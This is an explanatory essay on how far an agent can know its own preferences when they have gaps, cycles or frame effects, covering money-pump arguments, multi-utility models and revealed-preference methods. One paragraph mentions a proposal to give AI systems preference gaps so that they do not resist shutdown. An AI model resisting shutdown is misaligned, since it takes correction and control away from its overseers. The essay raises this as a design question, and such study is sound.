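# Whether an agent can know what it would want when its values are unclear or inconsistent

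## What it means not to know what one wants

Decision theorists and economists use "agent" to mean anything whose choices among options can be described in terms of what it wants and believes. This includes people, firms, many animals and some computer programs. In the standard theory of rational choice, an agent has a settled ranking of its options and chooses the highest one available. Real agents often lack such a ranking. Their wants have gaps, conflict with one another, and shift when the same question is worded differently. Philosophers, psychologists, economists and designers of artificial agents have asked what there is to know about the wants of such an agent, and whether the agent or anyone else could find it out.

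Suppose a traveller choosing a holiday prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. (This case adapts one by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose character Francene pays to swap holiday tickets in line with the same preferences.) She can choose between any two of the cities without hesitation, but when all three are on offer, there is always another city she prefers to the one she names.

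### The basic terms

A preference is an agent's ranking of one option above another, whether or not the agent acts on it or reports it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes preferences from judgments that a single thing is good, because preferences are comparative, and from impersonal claims that one thing is better than another, because preferences belong to someone. The traveller's values are the things she wants for their own sake, such as company or quiet, and her preferences among cities ought to follow from them.

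An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them, meaning it ranks them exactly equal. They are transitive if, whenever the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. The traveller's preferences are complete but not transitive.

A utility function assigns higher numbers to preferred options. No utility function fits an agent who prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, because New York's number would have to be greater than itself. Utility functions also misrepresent an agent with incomplete preferences, who neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. Any two numbers are either equal or unequal, so assigning numbers to both options credits her with an indifference or a preference she doesn't have.

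A frame is a way of presenting a choice without changing the options. If the traveller holds two bookings and can use only one, a travel agent might ask which she wants to keep or which she wants to cancel. The possible outcomes are the same with either question.

### Five conditions that look alike

A cycle is only one way a person can fail to know where she wants to go. Suppose instead that the traveller says she cannot rank San Francisco and Los Angeles. She has always hated driving, though she has never put it into words, and nothing else about the two cities matters to her nearly as much. When a friend remarks that a week in Los Angeles means hours in a car, she sees at once that she would rather go to San Francisco. She already had a settled preference but had not discovered it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of incompleteness uniquely resolvable, meaning that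 there is exactly one way to fill in the missing ranking, which she can find through observation, introspection or inference.

Now suppose she knows everything relevant. In New York she would see her brother, whom she rarely sees; in San Francisco she would walk the coast alone, as she has wanted to for years. She prefers neither trip. She isn't indifferent either, because a free breakfast in New York would not settle the choice, whereas it would settle a choice between two equally good hotels. She has a preference gap, meaning there is no fact about which trip she prefers, but she can come to know that she has no preference. Some gaps may never close. The encyclopedia's example of an irresolvable case is a person who cannot say whether she prefers the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda, because she cannot compare the two losses on a common scale.

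When Francene's preferences form a cycle, there is a fact about which city she prefers in each pair. The cycle need not come from carelessness. She might prefer New York to San Francisco for its museums, San Francisco to Los Angeles for its walking, and Los Angeles to New York for its weather, while everything else in each comparison seems about equal to her. But she has no best city, so her preferences cannot guide her choice among the three. They would also let a dealer charge her repeatedly for swapping tickets. Carlsmith supposes that Francene, on reflection, would settle on New York, then San Francisco, then Los Angeles. That ordering keeps two of her three original preferences, but so do two others: San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York; and Los Angeles, New York, San Francisco. If something else about her favours one of these three orderings, such as caring far more about museums and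 walking than about weather, then she already had an overall ranking to discover. Otherwise, there is no correct way to repair the cycle.

The problem is harder when a person's answer depends on how the question is framed. Suppose the traveller keeps New York when the agent asks which booking to keep, but cancels New York when the agent asks which to cancel. The psychologist Eldar Shafir reported similar results in 1993, in problems that included holidays, lotteries and a custody dispute. The option with stronger merits and stronger drawbacks attracted more than its share of both choices and rejections. *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later* (Shafir and Cheek, 2024) reports new versions of the custody problem. In one, with 552 participants, 71% of those asked to award custody gave it to the parent with the more extreme attributes, and 57% of those asked to deny custody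 denied it to that parent. These figures add up to 128%, but would add up to about 100% if people answered consistently. If the two groups were alike, at least 28% of such people would award that parent custody under one question and deny it under the other.

FORRT's *Choosing versus rejecting*, an entry in an open-research group's catalogue of replication attempts, lists two failed attempts to replicate the finding. The multi-laboratory project Many Labs 2 found a small effect in the opposite direction, and a close replication with 1,026 participants found no consistent support. Shafir and Cheek answer that the old materials were out of date. "Average working hours", for instance, had been a neutral description of a parent but now counted in the parent's favour. Their second updated version gave a total of 119%. The defence is reasonable, but it comes from a team that includes the original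 author, and it implies that the effect appears only with carefully chosen descriptions.

When a frame changes the traveller's answer, she certainly has a response to each wording, but it is disputed whether she also has a preference between the cities. One of her answers may have been a slip that hid a real preference, and Shafir and Cheek give simple response errors a significant role in the pattern. Alternatively, she may have no preference beyond those two responses.

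Finally, the traveller may not yet have thought about any of these cities. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, hold that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation and have to build specific preferences out of more basic values. On that view, she does not yet have a preference between New York and Los Angeles. If her basic values allow only one sensible conclusion, her case is hardly different from that of the woman who hates driving. But if she would favour New York after thinking of museums first, and Los Angeles after thinking of beaches first, there is no fact yet about which she prefers. The encyclopedia's term for this is "multiply resolvable". Unlike with a lasting gap, thinking can produce a ranking here, but that ranking did not exist beforehand.

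### Ignorance and indeterminacy

An agent is ignorant of what she wants when there is a fact about which option she prefers but she does not know it, as with the woman who hates driving. Her wants are indeterminate when there is no such fact, as with the woman choosing between her brother and the coast.

An agent who doesn't know what she prefers and an agent who has no settled preference would both say "I don't know", and the two states may feel much the same. The first agent needs more evidence, or needs to make better use of the evidence she has. For the second, no evidence about her present wants will reveal an answer, and something such as a decision or a new experience would have to create one. An agent may also not know which situation she is in, and so keep searching for a preference that doesn't exist or give up on one that does.

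Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* opens a review of the experiments with a passage in which Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler compare three views of values to three baseball umpires. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them. On the matching view, values exist before anyone asks about them, as body temperature exists before anyone measures it, and people may report them with some bias. The second calls pitches as they are, which matches the view that people know their values as directly as they know the multiplication table. The third says that pitches are nothing until he calls them, which matches the view that people construct their values when asked. Slovic thinks the research fits this last view best. When equivalent methods of asking produce different orderings of the same options, he writes, it becomes unclear in what sense preferences exist.

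The experiments allow that some of a person's wants exist before anyone asks about them, while others do not. The traveller already disliked driving before her friend spoke, but she had not yet ranked the two cities because she had never considered them. Indeterminacy can also be limited to particular comparisons. She may have no preference between New York and San Francisco and still definitely prefer either to a week in an airport hotel.

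Some of the literature uses "uncertainty" for both ignorance and indeterminacy, which makes them easy to confuse. *Value uncertainty and value instability in decision-making*, by Hermerén, Brinck and colleagues, calls a person uncertain about her values if, at a given time, she cannot decide how they rank or how far apart they are. One example is a doctor who knows what a course of antibiotics will do for the patient and what it will add to bacterial resistance, but is unsure how to weigh one patient's good against the population's. More medical facts would not help. The paper then links this uncertainty with absolute indeterminacy, where nothing can settle the ordering. The definition does not justify that link, because an inability to decide can come from ignorance as well as from indeterminacy. The woman who hated driving, for example, could not decide until her friend spoke.

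Hermerén and colleagues use a separate term, value instability, for rankings that change over time. A traveller may clearly prefer New York on Monday and Los Angeles on Friday. There is a fact about what she wants on each day, but there may be no fact about what she wants that holds for the whole week, which matters if she has to book in advance.

### Goals in a slot and goals spread through a mind

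The distinction would cause little trouble for some agents. Carlsmith imagines Clippy, a robot whose programmers have written the goal of maximising paperclips into a dedicated part of its architecture, its "utility function slot". Clippy's behaviour reveals its goal but doesn't determine it. If Clippy orders a crate of staples by mistake, an engineer can confirm the mistake by checking the slot. If Clippy could not inspect its own slot, it might not know what it wants, but the slot would still contain the answer.

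As far as anyone has found, the traveller has no separate record of what she wants. Her wants are spread through habits, feelings and beliefs: she books New York because she always has, she cheers up in sunshine, and she believes that serious people visit museums. An observer who wants to call one of these her real want and another a distortion has no record to check against. Some philosophers appeal to what an idealised version of her would want, such as one with more information or more time to reflect. But it is disputed whether an agent without such a record has any wants beyond what her behaviour and reflection already show.

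*We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* holds that a person can be wrong about her own values. It treats values as a high-level cognitive structure in the mind, distinct from what she says she prefers, what she chooses and what gives her a momentary thrill. Its main evidence is the way people talk. Someone who says "I thought I wanted X" and then reports that X was a disappointment is describing a mistaken belief about her own values, not just a change in her urges.

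That is good evidence that people have beliefs about their values, but weaker evidence that those beliefs have a definite object. A footnote in the same essay concedes that a reasoner can have beliefs about things that do not exist, such as the whereabouts of a dog he does not own. The post *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence* defends the opposite position. It discusses Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. The law is usually stated by comparing a proxy with a person's true values. According to the post, the assumption that a person has some specific set of true values turns out to be false once one tries in detail to model a human being and infer them.

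### Two inquirers and four kinds of evidence

Both the traveller and a designer may want to know what the traveller wants. A designer here is anyone who builds something meant to serve her wants, such as an engineer working on an automated assistant or an official writing a survey that will guide public spending. AI researchers have a practical interest in the question. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) uses "preferentist" for the common view that AI systems will be safe and act in accordance with human values if they follow human preferences. The paper objects that preferences leave out much of what human values mean to the people who hold them, and that utility functions overlook the possibility that some values cannot be measured on a common scale.

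A designer can make more than one assumption here without noticing. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* lists them as separate hypotheses. One is that a utility function is often a useful model of human preferences. A much stronger one is that a given person's values would converge to a particular utility function if she had enough time and resources to reflect. The first could hold for the traveller without the second. A utility function might predict most of her bookings tolerably well even if the values she reached through reflection depended on where she started.

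Survey designers have long assumed that people have reasonably well-defined opinions about what is desirable, and that careful questioning brings these out without altering them. *Knowing What You Want* (2011) describes this as an article of faith among students of judgment. The assumption is sound enough if the traveller has a settled preference she has not discovered. If she has not yet formed one, the question may help to produce the answer, and the designer may then record as hers a ranking that the questionnaire partly shaped. When she fills a gap by deciding, the resulting preference is at least her own, but a designer who fills it for her has added a preference rather than found one.

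Both inquirers draw on the same four kinds of evidence. An observer uses the agent's choices to attribute a revealed preference. The agent's reports give a stated preference, the one she expresses when asked. Reward signals are felt or neural responses to an experience, such as pleasure or disgust. Considered endorsement is what the agent stands by after thinking a matter over. These four can conflict. The traveller may book Los Angeles three years running, tell her friends that she loves New York, feel happiest on the coast near San Francisco, and conclude after an evening's thought that a week with her brother would be the best use of her time.

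An example in the essay on reward and values involves the last two kinds. A diner tries escamoles and enjoys them, then learns that they are ant larvae and feels disgust. On reflection, he attributes the disgust to a general aversion to insects, which he would have felt whatever his values, so he partly discounts it. He has access to the pleasure, the disgust and his reasons for discounting the disgust. A designer with only the restaurant's records could see that he ordered the dish once and, if disgust put him off on his next visit, that he did not order it again, but could not tell which of his reactions he stands by.

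## Preferences with gaps and cycles

A person who says she has no preference between two options may rank them exactly equal, or she may have a preference gap. A single choice won't show which, because she might toss a coin in either case. The small-improvement test distinguishes the two by making one option slightly better, in a way she cares about, and leaving everything else the same. If she had ranked the options equal, she would now prefer the improved one. If she still has no preference, she had a preference gap, like the traveller for whom a free breakfast failed to settle the choice between New York and San Francisco.

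Elliott Thornley's essay *There are no coherence theorems* contrasts two cases. In the first, an agent doesn't mind which of two pots of $10 she gets, but she prefers one if it holds an extra dollar. In the second, she has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg may leave her just as torn.

In this test, an improvement that changes nothing is evidence of a gap, but one that produces a preference is only weak evidence of indifference, because a large enough sum would presumably tip the choice between the egg and the album too. Indifference requires that every improvement, however small, break the tie. In his definitions in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson treats a supposed gap as indifference if any worsening of either option would end it, because the distinction would make no practical difference.

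Limited senses can also make an agent seem to have a gap in her preferences. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker with a sweet tooth who can taste the difference between one lump of sugar and three, but not between one and two or between two and three. She cares only about taste, so she is indifferent between one lump and two. Adding two lumps to the one-lump cup improves it for her, yet she still doesn't prefer it to the two-lump cup. The test would wrongly count this as a gap, because it assumes that indifference is transitive and hers isn't.

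### Several utility functions instead of one

Economists represent gaps by giving an agent a set of utility functions. In this model, the agent prefers one option to another only if every function ranks it higher. Suppose one of the traveller's functions scores trips for company and the other scores them for quiet. The week with her brother in New York is A = (3, 1), and the week alone on the coast near San Francisco is B = (1, 3). A scores higher for company and B for quiet, so she prefers neither to the other.

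A better hotel turns the New York trip into A+ = (3.5, 1.5). She prefers A+ to A because it scores higher on both counts. But A+ scores higher than B for company (3.5 to 1) and lower for quiet (1.5 to 3), so she still has no preference between those two. No single utility function could reproduce this pattern, because if it gave A and B the same number, it would have to give A+ a higher number than both.

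The same figures show how a gap can be wide or narrow. If company has weight w and quiet has weight 1 − w, then A is worth 1 + 2w, B is worth 3 − 2w, and A+ is worth 1.5 + 2w. If the traveller's values allow any weight from 0 to 1, she has no preference between A+ and B, just as she has none between A and B. If they allow only weights between 0.45 and 0.55, she still has no preference between A and B, which tie at 0.5, but she prefers A+ to B, because A+ is worth more at every weight above 0.375. Had A+ improved on A by only 0.05 on each score, rather than 0.5, she would have had no preference between A+ and B even with this narrower range. An inquirer could estimate how wide her gap is by trying improvements of different sizes.

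The economist Robert Aumann argued in 1962 that rational preferences need not be complete, meaning that a rational agent can leave some pairs of options unranked. In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2004), Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok drop completeness but keep the other usual conditions on preferences between lotteries, which assign probabilities to prizes. These conditions are transitivity, independence (mixing two lotteries with a third, in the same proportions, does not change which of the two the agent prefers) and continuity (roughly, preferences do not jump when probabilities change very slightly). They show that an agent who meets these conditions has a set of utility functions such that she ranks one lottery at least as high as another exactly when every function gives it at least as high an expected value. The set is unique in a well-defined sense, so there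 is a fact about which pairs of lotteries she ranks and which she doesn't.

If each function only has to score the preferred lottery "at least as high", she can strictly prefer one lottery to another even though some functions in the set score them equally. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, identifies the preferences that a suitably compact set of functions can represent without such ties, so that every function gives the strictly preferred lottery a higher number.

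### What a gap might be

The mathematics doesn't explain why the traveller's functions rank the trips differently. Perhaps one function is correct and she doesn't know which. The small-improvement test can't rule this out. If she suspects that one trip would suit her far better but can't tell which, a nicer hotel in New York won't help her decide. The trips could pass the test even if she valued them equally without realising it. If she does have a hidden preference, knowing what she wants means finding the correct function, as the woman who hated driving did when her friend mentioned the car.

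John Broome, a philosopher and economist, explains such cases by vagueness. He thinks "better than" has borderline cases, as "bald" does. He writes about which of two things is better, but the idea also applies to preference. Each function in the set would then be one acceptable way of making the traveller's preferences precise, and it would be neither true nor false that she prefers New York. If she knew which weights fit her wants and which did not, she would know everything about what she wants. Some philosophers think vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate. If they are right, she has a hidden preference after all, though she may never be able to find it.

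Ruth Chang, another philosopher, thinks that two options can be on a par, which is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She argues for it with a chain of small changes. The chain starts with a dismal week in New York in which the traveller's brother can spare her ten minutes, which is clearly worse than the coast. His visit is then lengthened a few minutes at a time until he is free all week. Chang holds that so small a change cannot make two comparable options incomparable, so the full week must still be comparable with the coast, even though it is neither better nor worse nor equal. The weak point is the step about small changes, which resembles the claim that losing one hair never makes anyone bald. Chang has to show that her chain is different, and a defender of vagueness will doubt it. If she is right, the traveller would know how the trips compare, namely that they are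 on a par.

All three accounts predict the same choices, at least until she reflects further and arrives at a ranking. Even then, to tell the accounts apart, she would have to know whether reflection had found the ranking or produced it.

Gustafsson suggests that a preference is a disposition to mentally rank options in a certain way if one were to compare them. Just as a calculator can work out sums it doesn't store, a person can have complete preferences over cities she has never thought about. This answers the objection that nobody could hold in mind all the rankings completeness requires. But the traveller still has no settled preference if her ranking depends on whether she thinks of museums or beaches first.

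### Charging for a circle

Many decision theorists regard both gaps and cycles in preferences as irrational. Their main argument is that such preferences can lead an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. A scheme that exploits an agent in this way is called a money pump.

In Gustafsson's opening example, set in 1955, a professor has three possible contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). He prefers A to B and B to C, because each time he gains prestige for a small loss of salary. But he prefers C to A, because the extra $1,000 outweighs the lower rank. He starts with A and pays the dean $20 to exchange it for C, $20 to exchange C for B, and $20 to exchange B for A. He now has his original contract and is $60 poorer, although in each exchange he preferred what he got to what he gave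 up.

A professor who knew the dean's plan could escape it by reasoning backwards from the last offer. If he ever held B, he would pay to get A back, so accepting the second exchange would leave him with A and $60 poorer. He would rather have C and be $20 poorer, so he would accept the first exchange, which gives him something he wanted, and refuse the second.

Gustafsson answers with a scheme that works on people who look ahead. The dean makes up to three offers, and the professor holds A until he accepts one:

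1. Pay $20, keep A, and hear no more offers.
2. Exchange A for B.
3. Exchange A for C.

At the third offer he would take C, since he prefers it to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore lead to C, and he prefers B to C, so he would accept B. Refusing the first offer would therefore lead to B, so he pays the $20 to keep A as long as he prefers A to B by more than $20. He could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers, and he knew that from the start. If his preferences are steady enough, a longer series of offers can extract more than $1,000,000 from him.

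Gustafsson assumes that whether a person is rational cannot depend on the luck of which situations she meets. So on his view, even if deans like this are rare, a single possible situation in which cyclic preferences would cost her money is enough to show that they are irrational.

A better defence questions whether the preferences are cyclic at all. Someone might prefer staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but choose mountaineering over staying at home because staying at home would then be cowardly. Staying at home when it is cowardly and staying at home when it is not are different options, and once she separates them, her preferences form an ordinary ranking. She might discover this by asking why she would choose mountaineering.

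Someone could abuse this move by redescribing outcomes until no behaviour counted as a cycle. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* illustrates this with a system that trades a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie. If values apply only to the final snack, these trades are consistent only with valuing all three equally. But if values can apply to whole sequences of events, some set of values fits any behaviour, since one can always give the highest score to whatever the system did. Gustafsson proposes counting two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. This rule is sensible, but it requires a judgment about which concerns are reasonable, which the agent's preferences alone do not supply.

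### The harder case against gaps

Gaps are harder to exploit. Suppose the traveller holds a ticket to New York (A). A dealer offers her a ticket to San Francisco (B) in exchange, and she has no preference between them, so she may accept. He then offers to return the New York ticket if she gives him the San Francisco ticket and $20. If she still has no preference between the two options when New York comes with a $20 loss, she may accept again, and so pay $20 for a ticket she already had. Thornley credits this example to Chang.

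Unlike the professor, the traveller doesn't have to trade. Her preferences allow her to accept or refuse either exchange, and she might stop once she has the San Francisco ticket, in which case the dealer has only swapped one ticket for another. The question is whether she can rule out the bad sequence without giving up the gap in her preferences.

Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is worse, by one's own preferences, than an option one turned down earlier. Having given up New York for San Francisco, the traveller would refuse New York less $20. If her strict preferences are transitive and she knows which offers are coming, the policy never makes her act against a preference. Suppose she must choose between Y and Z and prefers Y, but the policy forbids Y because it is worse than X, which she turned down earlier. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X, so both options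 are worse than one she could have had. She would have foreseen this and avoided reaching this choice.

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives a general rule for choosing with incomplete preferences. It builds on Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), which argued that rationality does not require complete preferences. Under Petersen's rule, an agent looks at the plans still open to it and sets aside those its preferences exclude, then any that were worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier stage. It can choose any plan that remains. Petersen proves that such an agent avoids schemes that would force it into a loss and schemes that would merely allow one, even when chance affects the outcome.

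Gustafsson rejects the step this argument relies on. He argues that only the options still available should guide the traveller's choice. By the time the dealer makes his second offer, she has already given up her original ticket, so it is a sunk cost. If she has no preference between San Francisco and New York less $20, it is rational to take either. If she ends up losing $20, her mistake must have been giving up New York in the first place. A careful traveller would therefore refuse to start trading when it might leave her worse off and could not get her anything she prefers to the ticket she has.

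He then uses this caution against her. The dealer makes four offers in turn, and she holds her New York ticket until she accepts one:

1. Pay $10, keep New York, and hear no more offers.
2. Pay $20, keep New York, and hear no more offers.
3. Exchange New York for San Francisco.
4. Exchange New York for San Francisco and pay $10.

The prices are illustrative, since Gustafsson gives the structure in symbols. She reasons backwards from the fourth offer, which she might accept or refuse. If she refused the third offer, she could end up with San Francisco less $10, which is worse than getting San Francisco at once by accepting, and she could not get anything she prefers to San Francisco. So she would accept the third offer. At the second, she has no preference between New York less $20 and San Francisco, and might choose either. Refusing the first offer could then cost her $20 instead of $10,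 with no chance of anything she prefers. So she accepts it and pays $10 to keep a ticket that she could have kept for free.

Thornley's policy blocks this scheme as well. A traveller who refused to pay $10 would not later pay $20, and one who refused San Francisco would not later pay extra for it. She can see this in advance, so she can safely refuse the first offer. The dispute is therefore about whether past options may influence a present choice. As Gustafsson argues, her preferences don't make it wrong to take the worse New York ticket once the better one is gone, but they don't make it wrong to refuse it either. A habit of refusing has no drawback and prevents losses, so it seems a good way to choose when her preferences don't settle the matter. Gustafsson's argument shows that gaps are irrational for someone who must always ignore the past, but it does less to show why anyone with gaps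 should ignore it.

As Thornley notes, Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for the remaining conditions of expected utility theory, including full transitivity, assume that preferences are complete. Gustafsson's argument against cycles does not need that assumption.

### An agent as a committee

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, once defended gaps in a different way, by arguing that any agent with incomplete preferences behaves like a committee if nobody can exploit it. Each member has a complete ranking, and the committee makes a trade only if no member objects. This is the set of utility functions again, with each function belonging to one member. *Why Not Subagents?*, which Wentworth wrote with David Lorell, recounts the argument and gives the example of two friends who have to share a pizza.

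| Utility for | Sausage | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| John | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. David likes anchovy more than either, and John likes it less than either, so the pair has no joint preference between anchovy and either of the other toppings. Improving mushroom to pepperoni doesn't settle the comparison with anchovy, so by the small-improvement test, their joint preferences have a gap.

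Four years after defending the committee, Wentworth changed his mind. He and Lorell argue that the friends could do better by signing a contract before any pizzas are on offer. John gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David gives up his on swapping anchovy for pepperoni. The pair then has a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. If one swap is likely to come up more often than the other, the friends can decide by random draw whether each concession takes effect, setting the odds so that they expect to eat anchovy as often as before. They end up with less mushroom and more pepperoni, which both want. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with gaps like this one have an incentive to close them.

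They present the argument as a sketch and list several difficulties. The friends must agree about which offers are likely. They also have to think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, which is odd unless a designer or natural selection arranged the deal for them. The veto rule itself causes some of the loss. Suppose the friends hold a mushroom pizza, and know that they can exchange it for anchovy and then exchange anchovy for pepperoni. If they decide whether to veto each exchange in isolation, they keep the mushroom pizza. An agent following Petersen's rule would look at where the exchanges lead, see that pepperoni beats mushroom, and end up with either anchovy or pepperoni, without first completing its preferences.

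Wentworth replies that Petersen's agent still completes its preferences, only sooner. Once it has picked a plan, it behaves as though it had a complete ranking that favoured that plan. Petersen gives the example of a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will stop, but it chose its direction arbitrarily. Petersen also proves that, under certain assumptions, some choices remain arbitrary however many new options appear. If the options fall into classes that the agent can compare internally but not with one another, each class will always contain at least one option that the agent could arbitrarily choose.

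The disagreement matters in practice because Thornley has proposed building AI systems with preference gaps so that they will not resist being shut down. For that purpose, what a system does after picking a plan matters a great deal. Petersen has the stronger case about what the mule wanted. An observer who arrived late would see the mule walking steadily towards hay and might conclude that it preferred hay, even though it had no such preference when it set off.

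### Which preference should change

Suppose that Gustafsson is right and the traveller must close her gap. She could give company a weight of 0.7, which makes New York worth 2.4 and San Francisco 1.6, or a weight of 0.2, which makes New York worth 1.4 and San Francisco 2.6. Either weight makes her preferences complete and transitive, so no dealer can pump her. She would be equally safe from dealers whether she spent every holiday with her brother or never visited him again. The friends' contract has the same limitation. It closes their gaps by bargaining and a random draw, and neither uncovers a joint ranking they already had.

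The professor, like Francene with her holiday cities, could break his cycle by reversing any one of three preferences, and the dean's scheme gives him no reason to reverse one rather than another. A money pump shows at most that something in a combination of preferences must change. The professor could accept every step of Gustafsson's argument and still not know whether he cares more about his title or his salary.

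## What choices reveal about inconsistent preferences

The professor might try to find out whether he cares more about title or salary by looking back at the jobs he has accepted. Economists have relied on this kind of evidence since 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed basing consumer theory on purchases, which, unlike utility, can be observed. In his theory, a shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals a preference for the first.

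### A test of consistency

Samuelson required that a shopper who reveals a preference for one basket over another never reveal the opposite preference. Suppose the traveller spends $50 a day on museum tickets and boat trips. In New York, where a ticket costs $10 and a boat trip $20, she buys one ticket and two boat trips. In San Francisco, where the prices are reversed, she buys two tickets and one boat trip. The San Francisco basket would have cost only $40 in New York, so she could have bought it there and had $10 left for something extra. If she likes having more, she must rank the New York basket higher. But the New York basket would also have cost only $40 in San Francisco, so by the same reasoning her purchase there implies that she ranks the San Francisco basket higher.

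A contradiction can also run through three or more baskets, as Francene's preferences run through three cities. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that such loops are the only obstacle to finding a utility function. Given a finite record of prices and purchases, he looked for a utility number u for each purchase and a positive number λ (roughly, what an extra dollar was worth to the shopper at the time) such that, for every pair of purchases i and j,

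u_j ≤ u_i + λ_i × (cost of basket j at the prices of purchase i − amount spent on purchase i).

If basket j would have been cheaper, the bracket is negative and j must get a lower number than i. For the traveller this means that u_SF ≤ u_NY − 10λ_NY and u_NY ≤ u_SF − 10λ_SF. Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −10(λ_NY + λ_SF), which is impossible when both λs are positive. Afriat showed that suitable numbers exist whenever the record contains no contradictory loop, and that they yield a utility function that fits every purchase. A record with such a loop fits no utility function on which more is better. (Without that proviso, indifference to everything would fit any record at all.)

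A shopper who passes the test may still reveal very little about her preferences. Suppose the traveller had spent only $40 a day and bought more of whatever was cheaper: two museum tickets and one boat trip in New York, one ticket and two boat trips in San Francisco. She couldn't have afforded the New York basket in San Francisco or the San Francisco basket in New York, so her purchases don't show which she prefers. They fit some utility functions that rank the New York basket higher and others that rank it lower.

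Failing the test also doesn't show which choice was mistaken. Afriat later proposed measuring an inconsistency by how far one would have to shrink the shopper's budgets before it disappeared. For the traveller who spent $50 a day, the budgets would have to shrink by a fifth. This is a useful measure of how much money her inconsistency might be costing her, but it doesn't show whether she bought the wrong basket in New York or in San Francisco.

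### The same act, different wants

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, objected that one act can express very different wants. Suppose a host offers a guest a small apple and a medium one, and she takes the small one. When he offers a large one as well, she takes the medium one. By Samuelson's rule she has contradicted herself, since she has chosen the small apple over the medium one and the medium one over the small. But both times she wanted as much fruit as she could have without taking the largest piece. Similarly, a guest who declines the last apple may be hungry but want to be polite.

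The observer could remove the contradiction by treating "the medium apple" and "the medium apple when it is the largest" as different options, just as staying at home is a different option when it is cowardly. But to do this correctly, he has to know something about table manners and how much this guest cares about them. The post *Do I contradict myself?* makes the same point using the example of a person whose favourite film depends on his mood. He would like more control over his moods but would not want to be rid of them, so his changing choice of film is part of what he wants. The post concludes that behaviour alone cannot show whether someone is inconsistent.

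The philosopher Daniel Hausman adds that choices reveal preferences only in combination with beliefs. Suppose the traveller books a trip to Los Angeles because she thinks her brother has moved there, when he is still in New York. She chose Los Angeles over New York, but she would rather be where he is. Someone who wanted to avoid him and knew he was still in New York might make the same booking. An observer who saw the booking could work out her preferences if he already knew her beliefs, or her beliefs if he knew her preferences, but he couldn't work out either from the booking alone.

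In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), Hausman defines a preference as a judgment. An agent prefers one option to another when it ranks that option higher after considering everything it thinks is relevant to how much it values each. On this definition, a choice is evidence of a preference, and as with other evidence, interpreting it requires knowing how it came about.

### Keeping the rankings that no frame overturns

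The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious way to use a record of choices that fails the consistency test. They distinguish the objects on offer from the "ancillary conditions", or frames, such as the order of dishes on a cafeteria counter. Frames may affect the choice, but an evaluator treats them as irrelevant to the objects' merits. Bernheim and Rangel count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available (Thoma 2020, *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*). They leave a pair unranked when two frames lead to opposite choices.

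If the traveller keeps New York when asked one question and cancels it when asked another, the method doesn't rank New York against San Francisco. But if she chooses either city over a week in an airport hotel however the question is worded, the method still ranks both cities above the hotel.

The method also removes cycles. Suppose that, when offered two cities, she always chooses New York over San Francisco, San Francisco over Los Angeles, and Los Angeles over New York, but she chooses San Francisco when offered all three. New York then no longer ranks above San Francisco, because she has chosen San Francisco when New York was available. The other two rankings remain, because she never chooses Los Angeles when she can have San Francisco, or New York when she can have Los Angeles. These rankings don't form a cycle, but they aren't transitive either, because San Francisco ranks above Los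 Angeles and Los Angeles above New York, while San Francisco and New York are unranked against each other. Whichever city she chose from the three, the cycle would disappear, because she always rejects that city when offered only it and a particular one of the other two.

This caution means that a single slip can erase a ranking. If she once clicks on the airport hotel by accident, she has chosen it when New York was available. Bernheim and Rangel therefore let the evaluator discard some choices before starting the analysis. Bernheim later gave two conditions for calling a choice a mistake: the person misunderstood her options in a way that conflicts with information she had, and she would have chosen something else without the misunderstanding. The accidental click probably meets both, but to show this the evaluator needs evidence of what she thought she was clicking on, which the booking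 record doesn't contain.

### Finding the ranking with the fewest contradictions

Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester proposed a bolder method in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* (2015). They take a person's preferences to be the complete ranking of options that her choices contradict least. When she chooses between two options at a time, they count the choices that contradict each possible ranking. When she chooses from larger sets, they count the rejected options that the ranking places above the one she chose, so choosing the lowest-ranked of three options counts as two contradictions.

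Suppose the traveller faces each pair of cities ten times. She chooses New York over San Francisco 8 times, San Francisco over Los Angeles 7 times and Los Angeles over New York 6 times. Her majority choices form a cycle. The ranking New York, San Francisco, Los Angeles contradicts 11 of her 30 choices: the 2 times she chose San Francisco over New York, the 3 times she chose Los Angeles over San Francisco and the 6 times she chose Los Angeles over New York. Each of the other five rankings contradicts more of her choices.

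| Ranking, best first | New York or San Francisco | San Francisco or Los Angeles | Los Angeles or New York | Total contradictions |
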